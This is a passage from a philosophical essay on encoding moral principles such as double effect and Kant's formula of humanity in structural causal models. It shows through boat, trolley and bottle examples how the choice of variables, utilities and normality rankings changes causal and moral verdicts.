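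The "not applicable" entries arise because HERA represents refraining as a separate action that appears in no equation, so refraining may let harm happen but never causes any. The model can therefore distinguish killing from letting die, which the simpler switch model could not. But Lindner and colleagues are not quite consistent about these entries, since their text twice calls refraining permissible under double effect. Taken literally, the five conditions would forbid refraining, because an action without consequences cannot have a good intended consequence, and this would leave the care robot with no permissible option.

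### The passenger overboard

Lindner and colleagues conclude that a crew may throw a passenger overboard to keep their ship afloat, even under a ban on harmful means. They acknowledge that this verdict seems to contradict the ban, but answer that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, because without it the ship sinks and he drowns anyway.

That is correct, but it does not explain the verdict. The ban applies to causal links between consequences, and the throw is an action. HERA permits the throw because the equations that determine whether the three passengers live do not include the big passenger's death. If the modeller keeps the throw but sets "big passenger dies" to false, the ship still floats and the three still live, so his death counts as a side effect.

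The but-for test does affect the sum, which covers only what the action caused. The sum leaves out his death, so drowning him does not reduce the total of 3 for the three people saved.

The Halpern–Pearl definition gives a better answer about his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a later version of it, in which the modeller may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. They illustrate it with Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own if she does not. The boat case has the same equations, with the crew's throw in place of Suzy's, the sinking in place of Billy's throw and the death in place of the broken bottle. The test goes as follows:

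1. The crew threw the man overboard, and he died.
2. The ship did not sink, so hold "ship sinks" at false. Now take away the throw. He is neither in the sea nor on a sinking ship, so he lives.
3. The throw is a single variable, so the cause contains nothing superfluous.

So the throw caused his death. The older version of the definition gives the same result.

This still does not trigger the ban on harmful means, which would require his death to be a cause of the three passengers' survival. No chain of equations leads from his death to their survival, so changing whether he dies cannot change whether they survive, whatever else the modeller holds fixed. The only effect is that the sum now includes his death and falls from 3 to 2, so HERA would still permit the throw.

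One more variable changes the verdict. Let "man overboard" stand for his being in the sea, and let the ship's staying afloat depend on it:

- man overboard := throw
- ship sinks := not man overboard
- big passenger dies := man overboard or ship sinks
- three die := ship sinks

Suppose being thrown into the sea is bad in itself, with a utility of −1. To test whether it is a means, we keep the throw but set "man overboard" to false, as if he had caught hold of the rail. The ship then sinks and the three die. A bad consequence is now a but-for cause of a good one, so HERA forbids the throw.

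| Model and causal test | Throw caused his death? | Sum | Harmful means? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, but-for | no | 3 | no | permitted |
| Original, Halpern–Pearl | yes | 2 | no | permitted |
| With "man overboard", but-for | no | 2 | yes | forbidden |
| With "man overboard", Halpern–Pearl | yes | 1 | yes | forbidden |

Unlike the old model, the new one can record something bad between the throw and the rescue. The old variables all depend on each other as before, and the new model adds no information about the ship, since everyone already knew that a man thrown overboard ends up in the sea.

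The verdict also depends on the utility assigned to the variable. If "man overboard" has a utility of 0, HERA permits the throw again. One argument for 0 is that being in the sea is bad for him mainly because he will drown, and his death already counts as −1. The argument against it is that the crew save the ship by putting him there, and a description that makes his drowning incidental is too convenient. Philosophers call this difficulty *the problem of closeness*, because an agent can describe the means so narrowly that the harm always falls outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the criticisms of double effect. A human can argue about the description after the fact, but HERA's designer has to choose one when writing the model, perhaps without noticing.

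### Where the intentions come from

In HERA, the modeller lists the agent's intentions by hand, which assumes that the modeller knows them. The formal rules exclude contradictory intentions and intentions that the action cannot influence, but they allow the modeller to leave out intentions that would count against the agent. The crew's list includes saving three people but omits getting a man into the sea. If the modeller added "man overboard" to the list, the throw would also fail the condition on intended harm.

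Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive intentions from the model and the agent's utilities. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. To test this, they hold the outcome at the value the action gives it and ask whether some alternative is now at least as good. In symbols, an agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if O belongs to some smallest set O′ for which

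E[u(*a*)] ≤ max E[u(*a′*, with O′ held at the values *a* gives it)]

where E[u] is expected utility and the maximum covers the alternatives *a′* in a chosen *reference set*.

If the five were going to live anyway, leaving the lever alone would be better, since nobody would die. The bystander who pulls the lever therefore intends to save them. If the one man were going to die anyway, pulling the lever would still be better, so the bystander does not intend his death.

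The phrase "some smallest set" covers cases of mixed motives. Louis plants a bomb that will kill Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If either victim were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other. A simpler test that checked each death separately would therefore count neither as intended. Holding both deaths fixed removes his reason to act, so he intends both. The test also counts the death as intended in the case of the malicious bystander, whom Berreby and colleagues' program would have let pass, because his wish to see the man dead is part of his utilities.

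Under the test, the crew in the original boat model intend the ship to stay afloat and the three to live, but they do not intend the big passenger's death. In the model with "man overboard", they also intend him to be in the sea, because they would have no reason to throw him if he were there anyway. With intentions derived this way, the throw breaks two of HERA's conditions instead of one.

Even when intentions are derived from the model, the verdict still depends on the choice of variables, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a trolley case called *loop*. The side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting him, his death and the trolley stopping, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If the hit and the death are one variable, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner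 consider the second model appropriate when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. With an extra variable, the agent can be excused here, whereas the crew in the boat case was condemned, because "man overboard" had a negative utility and the hit had none.

The modeller also has to choose the reference set. Suppose an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the effort of a rescue. He saves George, because that totals 9 and saving Tom and Jim totals 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to save George, and his intention does not involve the shoes. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends to spare his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the actions that seem appropriate from various viewpoints,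 such as society's. This is sensible, but it means a judgement about what the agent ought to have done can help determine what he intended.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that the modeller knows the agent's beliefs and preferences. In their approach, a utility of −1 for a death means that the agent would rather avoid it, whereas in HERA it means that the death is bad, whoever causes it.

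Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, make intention a basic term of the logic. They extend the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, I(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* intends φ at time *t*. Their version of double effect shares HERA's conditions on intention and means but changes the other two. It replaces the first with a requirement that the program be unable to prove that the agent ought not to do the action, and the fifth with a requirement that the action's net utility up to some time horizon exceed a threshold γ.

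They add that the agent should wish the situation were different, but leave this out of the formal version because the required reasoning is still too hard to automate. In their simulations, each death counts as −1 and γ is 0.5. The program allows the agent to divert a trolley away from two people and onto one, but forbids pushing a person in front of the trolley.

They reject the idea that a program can always infer intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most rational people do not intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. This example counts against using utilities alone, but it is a weaker objection to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who also use probabilities, although they concede that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win rather than intends to.

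Another of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's examples involves two self-driving cars with the same utilities and available actions. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them when it can. Both cars must hit either a dog or a human, and both hit the dog, but only the car without that intention complies with double effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that a car that likes killing dogs has different utilities. Specifying whether utilities measure what is good or what the agent wants removes much of the disagreement.

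Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead assume access to the agent's internal state. A planning program with an explicit goal easily meets this requirement, but a system that only turns inputs into actions does not, and asking it about its intentions means trusting its answers. In their simulations, the agent intends to save the two people because it believes it ought to. The researchers would prefer the agent to derive this obligation, but they entered it by hand to match experiments in which people receive the same instruction.

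Their test for a means differs from HERA's. To determine whether a bad effect helped bring about a good one, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. On the boat, the result would depend on how the encoding represents the danger. If the program adds up the passengers' weights, deleting the big man also removes the excess weight. The ship floats without him, so nothing that happens to him is a means, and adding "man overboard" doesn't change this. If the encoding directly states that the ship is sinking and that throwing him overboard prevents this, deleting him leaves the ship sinking, and he becomes a means.

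### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep blame separate from both causation and intention. Their *degree of blameworthiness* for an outcome starts from the difference the agent could have expected to make. Let δ be the probability of the outcome given the action *a*, minus its probability given an alternative *a′*, or 0 if that is negative. The alternative may have been costly, so they scale δ down:

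blame for *a* relative to *a′* = δ × (N − extra cost of *a′*) / N

The extra cost is 0 if the alternative cost no more than the action taken. The modeller chooses N, which must be larger than any action's cost, to reflect how much cost should excuse. If an alternative would certainly have prevented the harm at an extra cost of 20, blame is 0.8 when N is 100 and 0.2 when N is 25. The agent's overall blame is the highest figure for any alternative. The reduction for cost explains why we don't much blame Bob for failing to save Tom when the only way was to give up his own life.

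Blame is always for a particular outcome. If six people will die when an agent does nothing, and pulling a lever would lower the sixth person's risk of death from 1 to 0.2 without helping the other five, an agent who does nothing has no blame for the five deaths and, ignoring cost, a blame of 0.8 for the sixth. The probabilities need not be the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a fatal drug because he did not read the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he should have had, even if he thought the drug was safe.

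On the boat, the big passenger dies whatever the crew do, so their blame for his death is 0, even though they caused it by the Halpern–Pearl definition. If the ship had a 10% chance of staying afloat with him aboard, their blame would be 0.1, ignoring costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the same result in a harder case, adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that if he had not, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones caused the death and intended it, but if Black was certain to succeed, Jones has no blame for it. They find this reasonable, since in practice nobody can be certain of such a backup. But a program that used only the blame figure would excuse a deliberate poisoner, so it would also need the other two measures.

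Groups cause a related problem. If each of many fishermen has good reason to think that the others will overfish, each can believe his own catch makes almost no difference, and their individual blame may add up to much less than 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, with blame close to 1, and then dividing that blame among them. They leave how to divide it to further research.

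### People as means and as ends

HERA's original models do not represent people. The big passenger appears only as a variable for his death. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) adds people so that the models can apply Kant's rule that we must treat people always also as ends and never merely as means. Its *Kantian causal agency models* drop utilities and add background variables, a list of the people who matter morally, a set of goals for each action, and a relation that records which actions and consequences affect whom and whether the effect is good or bad.

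An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means". On the narrow reading, an action uses a person as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects that person and also helps to cause one of the goals. On the wide reading, an action uses a person as a means if the action or any of its direct consequences affects that person. The rule permits an action if everyone it uses as a means is also treated as an end. The bystander may therefore pull the lever under the narrow reading, since the man on the side track plays no part in saving the five, but not under the wide reading, because none of the goals benefits that man.

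In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Everyone gains, but the rule forbids the gift because Alice's happiness is only a way of pleasing Celia. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the rule permits the gift. In other cases the rule is more lenient than the doctrine of double effect. It allows a man to have his leg amputated to save his life, although the harm is a means, because the goal benefits the person harmed.

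In the boat case, the verdict depends on what the modeller enters in the relation that records who is affected. If the relation records only that the big passenger's death is bad for him, he does not count as a means on either reading, because by the but-for test the throw did not cause his death, and the rule permits the throw. If the modeller adds that the throw itself affects him, he counts as a means on both readings. None of the crew's goals benefits him, so the rule forbids the throw. This added entry has the same effect as the "man overboard" variable and is just as easy to leave out.

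Lindner and Bentzen admit that their but-for test fails when someone shoots a person who is already dying of poison. Their basic rule also lets Bob stand by while Alice drowns, since he is not using her for anything. They therefore add a principle requiring the agent to choose, among permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Their model still cannot account for one of Kant's own examples, in which he held that a talented person has a duty not to waste the talent. Laziness and hard work both have goals that benefit the person, and the model has no other way to distinguish them.

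### A causal model of how people judge

The models so far represent a case so that a program can apply a principle to it. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) uses structural equations to represent how people reach moral judgements. The theory of dyadic morality, from the social psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators, holds that people understand every moral situation as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable *patient*, the one who is harmed.

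The model has five variables. The agent's intentionality (A), the patient's vulnerability (P) and the degree to which the act causes harm (H) each depend on outside factors. Suffering (S) depends on P and H. Perceived wrongness (W) depends on A and S. For the final calculation, Varshney uses

W = k(A × P × H)^α

where k reflects the kind of act, such as whether it breaks a taboo, and α reflects how readily a community becomes outraged. Because the factors are multiplied, a zero for any of them makes W zero. This fits the fact that people see nothing wrong in smashing a rock. People who disagree do so because they perceive different values of A, P and H.

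Varshney adds three mechanisms that ordinary causal models do not have. First, people who see someone as a powerful agent find it hard to see the same person as vulnerable, and vice versa. Second, when a harm has no obvious victim or culprit, people supply one, such as "society" or "the system". Third, people infer intention from bad results. In the standard example, a chief executive who cares only about profit starts a programme with a known side effect on the environment. People call the side effect intentional if it does harm and unintentional if it does good, although the executive's attitude is the same in both cases. This third mechanism adds an arrow from suffering back to intention in the diagram, and Varshney accepts that the result is no longer a causal model.

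HERA and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention as settled before the outcome, but in the theory Varshney formalises, the outcome can change it. That may be accurate as psychology. Varshney does not defend or test the theory, but he does propose that AI systems could reason with it. Such a system would blame the executive for the harm but give no credit for the benefit, which its designer might not endorse. The theory also merges many victims into a single patient, and each individual's perceived vulnerability falls as the group grows. This helps to explain why people care more about one named victim than about thousands, but it is a poor basis for comparing five deaths with one.

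Varshney suggests that large language models could read a description of a case, identify the agent, the patient and the harm, and rate A, P and H from the standpoint of a particular community. Designers would not have to encode each case by hand, but they would still have to choose the formula. The ratings would also depend on the language model's tendencies, and Varshney notes that such models lean towards Western perspectives.

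### The limits of these systems

Lindner and colleagues say that one limitation of HERA is that each causal agency model must be built by hand. They partly address this by letting a robot spread its belief over several models and update as it learns what people value, but the robot's causal knowledge and list of intentions remain fixed. They also mention that the models contain no people, which rules out principles that depend on whether those harmed receive something in return. Finally, people may expect different decisions from robots than from humans, in which case principles written for humans may not suit robots. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) later extends the approach from single actions to whole plans.

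The 2025 survey by Zhong and colleagues finds that logic-based machine ethics systems are transparent, easy to trace and do well in clearly defined settings. Their main problem is that someone must encode all the relevant information in the formal language, which for now can only be done manually. The survey finds few full implementations for real situations. Nearly half of the surveyed papers that work from an ethical theory down to cases contain no evaluation. Some of these walk through a few example scenarios, which Zhong and colleagues do not count as evaluation.

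## Whether adding variables settles what caused what

Adding a single variable changed HERA's verdict on the passenger thrown overboard from permitted to forbidden. At least for verdicts about causation, theorems only partly support a designer's hope that such reversals happen only because the first model had too little detail, and that adding detail will eventually produce a verdict that further detail cannot change.

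Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that verdicts about what caused a particular outcome are partly subjective because the choice of variables is, even though the equations among the chosen variables are objective. After a serious traffic accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each could be right about the equations among the variables they chose. Halpern and Hitchcock still think some models are better than others. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused the accident has to be able to justify the model behind the argument, and the other side needs to know which objections to it are legitimate.

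### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not.

The simplest model has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT). The two throws play identical roles in this model, so both are causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition, as both launches were in the three-variable model of the lake. This answer is wrong for the story as told, though it would be right if both rocks had hit at once.

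The better model adds SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle):

- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

These equations are the same as those for the two factories in the preemptive case, with rocks in place of wastewater. Billy's throw fails the test for the same reason the medicine launch does. If Suzy doesn't throw and BH keeps its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. Suzy's throw still passes because, with BT set to 0, the bottle shatters exactly when she throws.

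Every equation in the small model is true of the story. The large model adds whose rock hit, and that changes the verdict on whether Billy was a cause from yes to no.

### Guidance on choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that extra variables change causal verdicts only when they change the pattern of paths in the model. This would explain why three variables suffice for the forest fire but not for the bottle. If a modeller inserted a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, there would still be just two paths to the forest fire, one from the lightning and one from the match. But adding SH and BH creates a third path to the broken bottle, which runs from Suzy's throw through her hit and Billy's miss.

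The range of values each variable can take matters as well. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers always obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict. If each officer's variable has only the values "orders them to march" and "gives no order", the model can't represent conflicting orders, so it can't express the rule. Each variable needs a third value for some other order. A variable's range can also build in an assumption. If a variable records whether Jones dies just before his 80th birthday or lives on, neither value fits a world in which he was never born. In a model with that variable, his birth therefore can't be a cause of his death, and Halpern and Hitchcock think this is the right result.

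Different variables should also be logically independent. If one variable is "Martha says hello" and another is "Martha says hello loudly", setting the first to false and the second to true makes no sense. The opposite mistake is to combine independent facts in one variable. Suppose H is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. The model then cannot represent both rocks hitting, or neither, and Halpern and Hitchcock note that Suzy's throw is no longer a cause under any contingency. Combining events from different times can cause the same problem. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. With one variable for "fire" and one for "camping", the equations are camping = 1 − fire and fire = camping, which have no solution. Separate variables for a May fire and a June fire remove the contradiction.

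The philosopher James Woodward has proposed largely similar criteria. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, a survey of the debate, the philosopher Jenn McDonald credits him with requiring that every combination of values be possible, that different variables stand for distinct things, and that the values of a variable cover all the alternatives. She also lists him among those who would admit only serious possibilities into a model. That criterion helps with omissions, although someone has to decide which possibilities are serious. For example, your plants died, and they would have lived if the Queen of England had watered them. If her watering them is not a serious possibility, a good model leaves it out, and her failure to water them did not cause their death.

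*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* adds that Woodward and others would exclude variables if interventions on them give misleading information. The usual example is total cholesterol. Casini, Moneta and Capasso explain that one component (LDL) causes heart disease and another (HDL) prevents it, so the effect of changing the total is unpredictable unless we know which component changes. A designer could easily make the same mistake in an ethical case by using one variable, "the nurse steps in", for both talking to the patient again and giving the antibiotic by force.

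McDonald, citing Woodward, says that criteria like these may be only rules of thumb, which a modeller can override for good reason. The criteria rule out bad models, but they usually leave several acceptable ones with different numbers of variables.

### A verdict that alternates without end

Halpern and Hitchcock raised the possibility of a sequence of ever larger models in which the verdict keeps changing. A lawyer could then reasonably object to any model in the sequence. If the verdict stopped changing at some model, that would be a strong reason to accept that model. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, worked out what can happen to the verdict as variables are added.

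Halpern first excludes additions that change the story. Adding a new route from Billy's throw to the bottle can make his throw a cause, but the model then describes a different event. A larger model is a *conservative extension* of a smaller one if it has the same exogenous variables, keeps all the old endogenous variables and preserves the relations among them. More exactly, if we set all but one of the old variables to any values, the remaining one must have the same value in both models, whatever the values of the exogenous variables. Halpern compares the new variables to details seen through a better magnifying glass. He proves that every statement about interventions on the old variables alone has the same truth value in both models. The five-variable bottle model is a conservative extension of the three-variable one.

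Even under this restriction, adding variables can keep changing the verdict forever. Halpern's Theorem 6.1 describes an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which the answer to "Did A = 1 cause B = 1?" alternates between no and yes, starting with no. Here are the first three models when the exogenous variable U is 1.

M₀ has two unrelated variables, A and B, which both take their values from U. Both are 1. Changing A has no effect on B, so A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1.

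M₁ adds a variable X, which also takes its value from U and is therefore 1. B is now 1 unless A and X are both 0. To test A, we set X to 0, so that B has the same value as A. With A at 1, B stays 1 when X returns to its actual value, so A = 1 is a cause of B = 1. The extension is conservative because, as long as nobody interferes with X, B is 1 whatever A is, as in M₀.

**M₂** adds Y, with the equation Y = X. B is now 0 in two situations: when A, X and Y are all 0, and when A is 1 and X differs from Y. To make B = 1 disappear by changing A to 0, we need X and Y both to be 0, and there are two ways to arrange this:

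- We can set X to 0 and let Y follow. But when we put A back to 1 and return Y to its actual value of 1, X and Y differ, so B is 0 and the test fails.
- We can set both X and Y to 0 by hand. But the definition requires B = 1 to hold even if only part of this change is in force. With A at 1 and only Y set to 0, X is 1 again, so B is 0 and the test fails.

So A = 1 is not a cause. This extension is conservative too, since X and Y never differ unless someone interferes with Y.

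| Model | New variable | B is 0 when | Is A = 1 a cause of B = 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M₀ | none | never | no |
| M₁ | X | A = X = 0 | yes |
| M₂ | Y | A = X = Y = 0, or A = 1 and X ≠ Y | no |

M₃ adds another variable like X, M₄ adds another like Y, and so on. The construction can start from any model in which A = 1, B = 1, and neither A nor B affects the other.

Halpern calls the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but doesn't think it causes trouble in practice. A child may first believe that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, then learn that the rock has to hit it, and revise some causal judgements. He argues that few further discoveries should matter, because we would probably have noticed already if a feature made a difference in ordinary circumstances. This is convincing for familiar things like bottles, but less so for a designer encoding an unfamiliar case, who has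 had little chance to notice which features matter.

### Normality and the stability theorems

The yes verdict in M₁ depends on a world in which X is 0, which Halpern describes as an abnormal value for X. To use this fact, he adds a *normality ordering* to the model. A *world* is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables, and the ordering compares worlds by how normal or typical they are. The notation s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and the comparisons are transitive, but some pairs of worlds may not be comparable.

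The definition of causation then also requires that the world in which the outcome disappears be at least as normal as the actual world. The test may undo unusual features of what happened but may not introduce them. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a commuter who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually heavy traffic and gets home ten minutes late. People blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would also have got him home on time. How the ordering works is a separate question from what should count as normal and whether moral rules come into it.

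Halpern's stability results need two assumptions. First, the larger model must keep the relevant old comparisons, so that setting some of the old variables leads to a world at least as normal as the actual one in the large model if and only if it does in the small model. Second, the larger model must *respect the equations* for each new variable, meaning that a world where a new variable departs from the value its equation gives it is never at least as normal as the actual one.

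Under these assumptions, if X = x is not a cause in the small model, it is not a cause in any conservative extension, unless some smaller part of X = x was already a cause in the small model (Theorem 6.3). The exception applies only when X stands for several variables, so when X is a single variable, a non-cause stays a non-cause (Corollary 6.4). The sequence above therefore stops at M₀, because M₁ requires a world in which X is 0 although X's equation makes it 1.

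Halpern illustrates the exception for combined causes with two scanners, B and C, that record a vote, and a collector that registers it only if both scanners do. The vote itself, scanner B's reading and the collector's output are each enough for the candidate to win. Scanner B's reading alone is a cause of the win. The two readings together are therefore not a cause, because a cause may not contain anything superfluous. Halpern then adds a variable on scanner B's direct route to the result, which works like "Billy's rock hits". Scanner B's reading alone is no longer a cause, and the two readings together become one. If another such variable is added on the collector's route, the two readings together are again not a cause. But the verdict on whether something is a cause can never go from yes to no and back to yes as variables are added (Corollary 6.5).

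A verdict about a single variable can therefore change at most once, from yes to no, as it did for Billy. A modeller can stop adding variables once the verdict is no, but may not know whether the next variable will overturn a yes.

Halpern admits that the assumption about respecting the equations is "clearly quite a strong one". The ordering compares worlds without regard to the circumstances of the case, and almost all of his own examples of causes rely on worlds that violate the equations. To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we consider a world in which neither child throws. In the circumstances both would, but there is nothing abnormal about two children not throwing rocks. Respecting the equation for a variable in effect means treating the value it took in this case as normal. Halpern thinks this is often reasonable for new variables, because things nobody mentions usually have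 their expected values, as when a story about coffee doesn't mention that there are no assassins in the room.

The boat case shows how the assumption can go wrong. In a model that contains only the crew's throw and the big passenger's death, the throw is not a cause, because he dies whatever they do. Adding the variable "ship sinks", which is true unless they throw him, is a conservative extension, but it makes the throw a cause, because he would have lived if nobody had thrown him and the ship had stayed afloat. If the larger model respects the equation for "ship sinks", that world may not count as at least as normal as the actual one, in which a crew drowns a passenger. The throw then remains a non-cause, as the theorem guarantees. But most people would surely call the world where he lives more normal, so in this case stability would preserve the wrong verdict.

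### Same equations, different verdicts

Halpern and Hitchcock had an independent reason for introducing normality. Suppose an assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison to counteract. Let NP be 1 if there is no poison, AD be 1 if there is antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. Then V = max(NP, AD), which has the same form as the equation for the forest fire, where it seems right to count both the lightning and the match as causes. A definition that uses only the equations must treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Philosophers call this *the problem of structural isomorphs*, and it led them to ask what makes a model *apt*, meaning good enough to draw causal claims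 from, since a model can evidently be accurate without being apt.

On the normality approach, the antidote is not a cause because the test requires a world with poison in the coffee, and such a world is less normal than the actual one. Halpern and Hitchcock give numerical ranks in which a higher number means less normal: 0 if the coffee contains neither substance, 1 if it contains one of them and 2 if it contains both. But under these ranks the antidote does count as a cause. The actual world, with antidote only, and the test world, with poison only, both have rank 1, so the test is allowed. Ranking poison as less normal than antidote fixes the problem, but it also shows that the verdict can depend on one number. Halpern and Hitchcock worry that normality gives the modeller too much freedom, because one can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world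 the test requires.

The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, in *Cause Without Default* (2017), would rather improve the model. They add a variable N for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

- N = min(1 − NP, AD)
- V = max(NP, N)

N is 0 in the actual case, so the antidote fails the test just as Billy's throw did. Blanchard and Schaffer consider the smaller model inapt because it left out some of the essential structure of the situation.

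McDonald (2025), in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, agrees with them in rejecting normality. She points out that nobody has explained which norms should count or how to weigh them when they conflict. She also objects that if the rules about who may take pens from a department's office help determine what caused what, then causation is no longer independent of human minds. But she finds "essential structure" too vague, because deciding what is essential seems to require already knowing the causal verdict.

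Halpern accepts that adding N is arguably the better solution to the poison case, but he does not think that variables can replace normality everywhere. In one example, the Republicans win a district overwhelmingly, and two people stay at home. Jill would normally vote Democrat, and Jack would normally vote Republican. In the simplest model, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory. When normality is taken into account, Jill's abstention is the better cause, because voting Democrat would have been normal for her but very strange for Jack. Halpern also points out that no theorem shows that extra variables can always replace normality. He has proved a similar result for another refinement of the definition, though some of the variables it produces are unnatural.

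McDonald replaces essential structure with a principle she calls *evident mediation*. A variable *fully mediates* between two others if it carries the whole influence of one on the other. If only Suzy throws, her rock's hitting the window fully mediates between her throw and the broken glass, so adding that variable to the model removes her throw from the equation for the glass. A variable *partially mediates* if it carries some of the influence but the earlier variable stays in the equation. N partially mediates in the poison case, because the equation for V contains both NP and N. McDonald holds that a modeller can safely leave out full mediators, but that an apt model must include every variable that would partially mediate between two existing variables if someone added it on its own and the model remained accurate.

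The principle explains why the bottle case needs the variable BH and the coffee case needs N, without appealing to norms. It also rules out the two-variable boat model, because "ship sinks" partially mediates between the throw and the death.

McDonald argues that the principle does not require a variable for every condition an effect depends on. A cue ball sends another ball into a pocket only if nothing blocks it and it doesn't explode or dissolve. But where there is nothing to block the ball, whether something blocks it does not depend on the shot, so a variable for blocking would not mediate. The principle requires that variable only if the model already has one for a possible obstacle. This keeps the requirement from going on without end, but it also means that what a model must contain depends on what its author has already put in.

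A harder problem is how to tell whether a model satisfies the principle. McDonald suggests looking for an obvious missing mediator and checking whether the model's verdicts match our intuitions about the case, though she concedes that this is not ideal. It may be good enough for a philosopher analysing causation, but a designer who wants a program to find causes in new cases has no intuitive verdict to check the model against.

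### Possibilities in the background

Evident mediation applies to accurate models, and McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that accuracy is itself relative. Suppose two lamps share a switch, and the first is on when the switch is up and the second when it is down. If we hold the wiring fixed, the lamps can't both be on, so "first lamp on" and "second lamp on" have to be values of one variable. If we allow that someone might have added another wire, both lamps can be on, and the same rules require two variables. The situation is the same in both cases, but the range of ways it could have gone, which McDonald calls a *modal profile*, is different.

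The choice of profile can change a causal verdict. In one of her examples, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. Suppose the greenhouse is unlocked for only 20 minutes a day, exactly when the biscuits are out on the far side of the palace. If we hold the timetable and the layout fixed, he must either eat biscuits or water the plant. A model with a single variable for this choice is then accurate, and his eating biscuits caused the plant's death. If he could have done both, that model is inaccurate and the biscuits are irrelevant.

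McDonald concludes that causation holds only relative to a modal profile. She thinks that once we fix the profile, what causes what is not up to us, but that no single profile is correct, so there is no uniquely correct causal structure. Adding variables will not remove this relativity, because each new variable needs a range, and the range depends on what we treat as possible. In an ethical case, this decision can matter a great deal. If the designer holds the palace timetable fixed, the Prince must choose between two things he cannot combine, whereas if the timetable can vary, the case is one of simple neglect.

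### What added detail can guarantee

Some causal verdicts hold in every conservative extension of a model, without any assumption about normality. Such an extension preserves every statement about interventions on the old variables, including the statement that the outcome would not have occurred without the act. A single act that passes this but-for test also counts as a cause under the basic Halpern–Pearl definition, so it remains a cause however many variables the modeller adds this way. Verdicts that depend on altering other circumstances as well as the act, as in overdetermination and preemption, may change.

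For those verdicts, two modellers can both add detail correctly and still disagree. Halpern discusses an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which a bulb is on if the switch points left and there is a battery on the left, or if the switch points right and there is a battery on the right. Both batteries are in place and the switch points right. In the model without extra variables, the left battery counts as a cause of the light, which seems wrong. If we add a variable for each of the two routes, it no longer does. But we can also write the same equation with the right battery in the role of the switch. When that battery is present, the bulb is on if the left battery is present or the switch points right. When it is absent, the bulb is on only if the left battery is present and the switch points left. If we add variables for these two mechanisms instead, the left battery remains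 a cause, and Halpern finds that verdict reasonable for a device that works this way.

Both models are conservative extensions of the same small model. Halpern calls the added variables "structuring" variables and says they need not correspond to anything in the physical circuit. They represent how the modeller thinks the device works, and the small model's equation fits both accounts equally well.

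These guarantees don't cover verdicts about permissibility. The boat model with "man overboard" is a conservative extension of the original, and HERA uses the but-for test, so every causal verdict about the old variables stayed the same. By McDonald's standard, "man overboard" is a full mediator that the modeller could safely leave out. Adding it still changed the moral verdict, because every consequence with a utility counts under double effect.

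## What a complete description of a case would have to contain

As the boat case showed, an encoding can contain enough detail to identify what caused what but still omit something that determines what is permissible. How much a complete encoding would have to contain depends on what "complete" means, and the word has at least four easily confused meanings.

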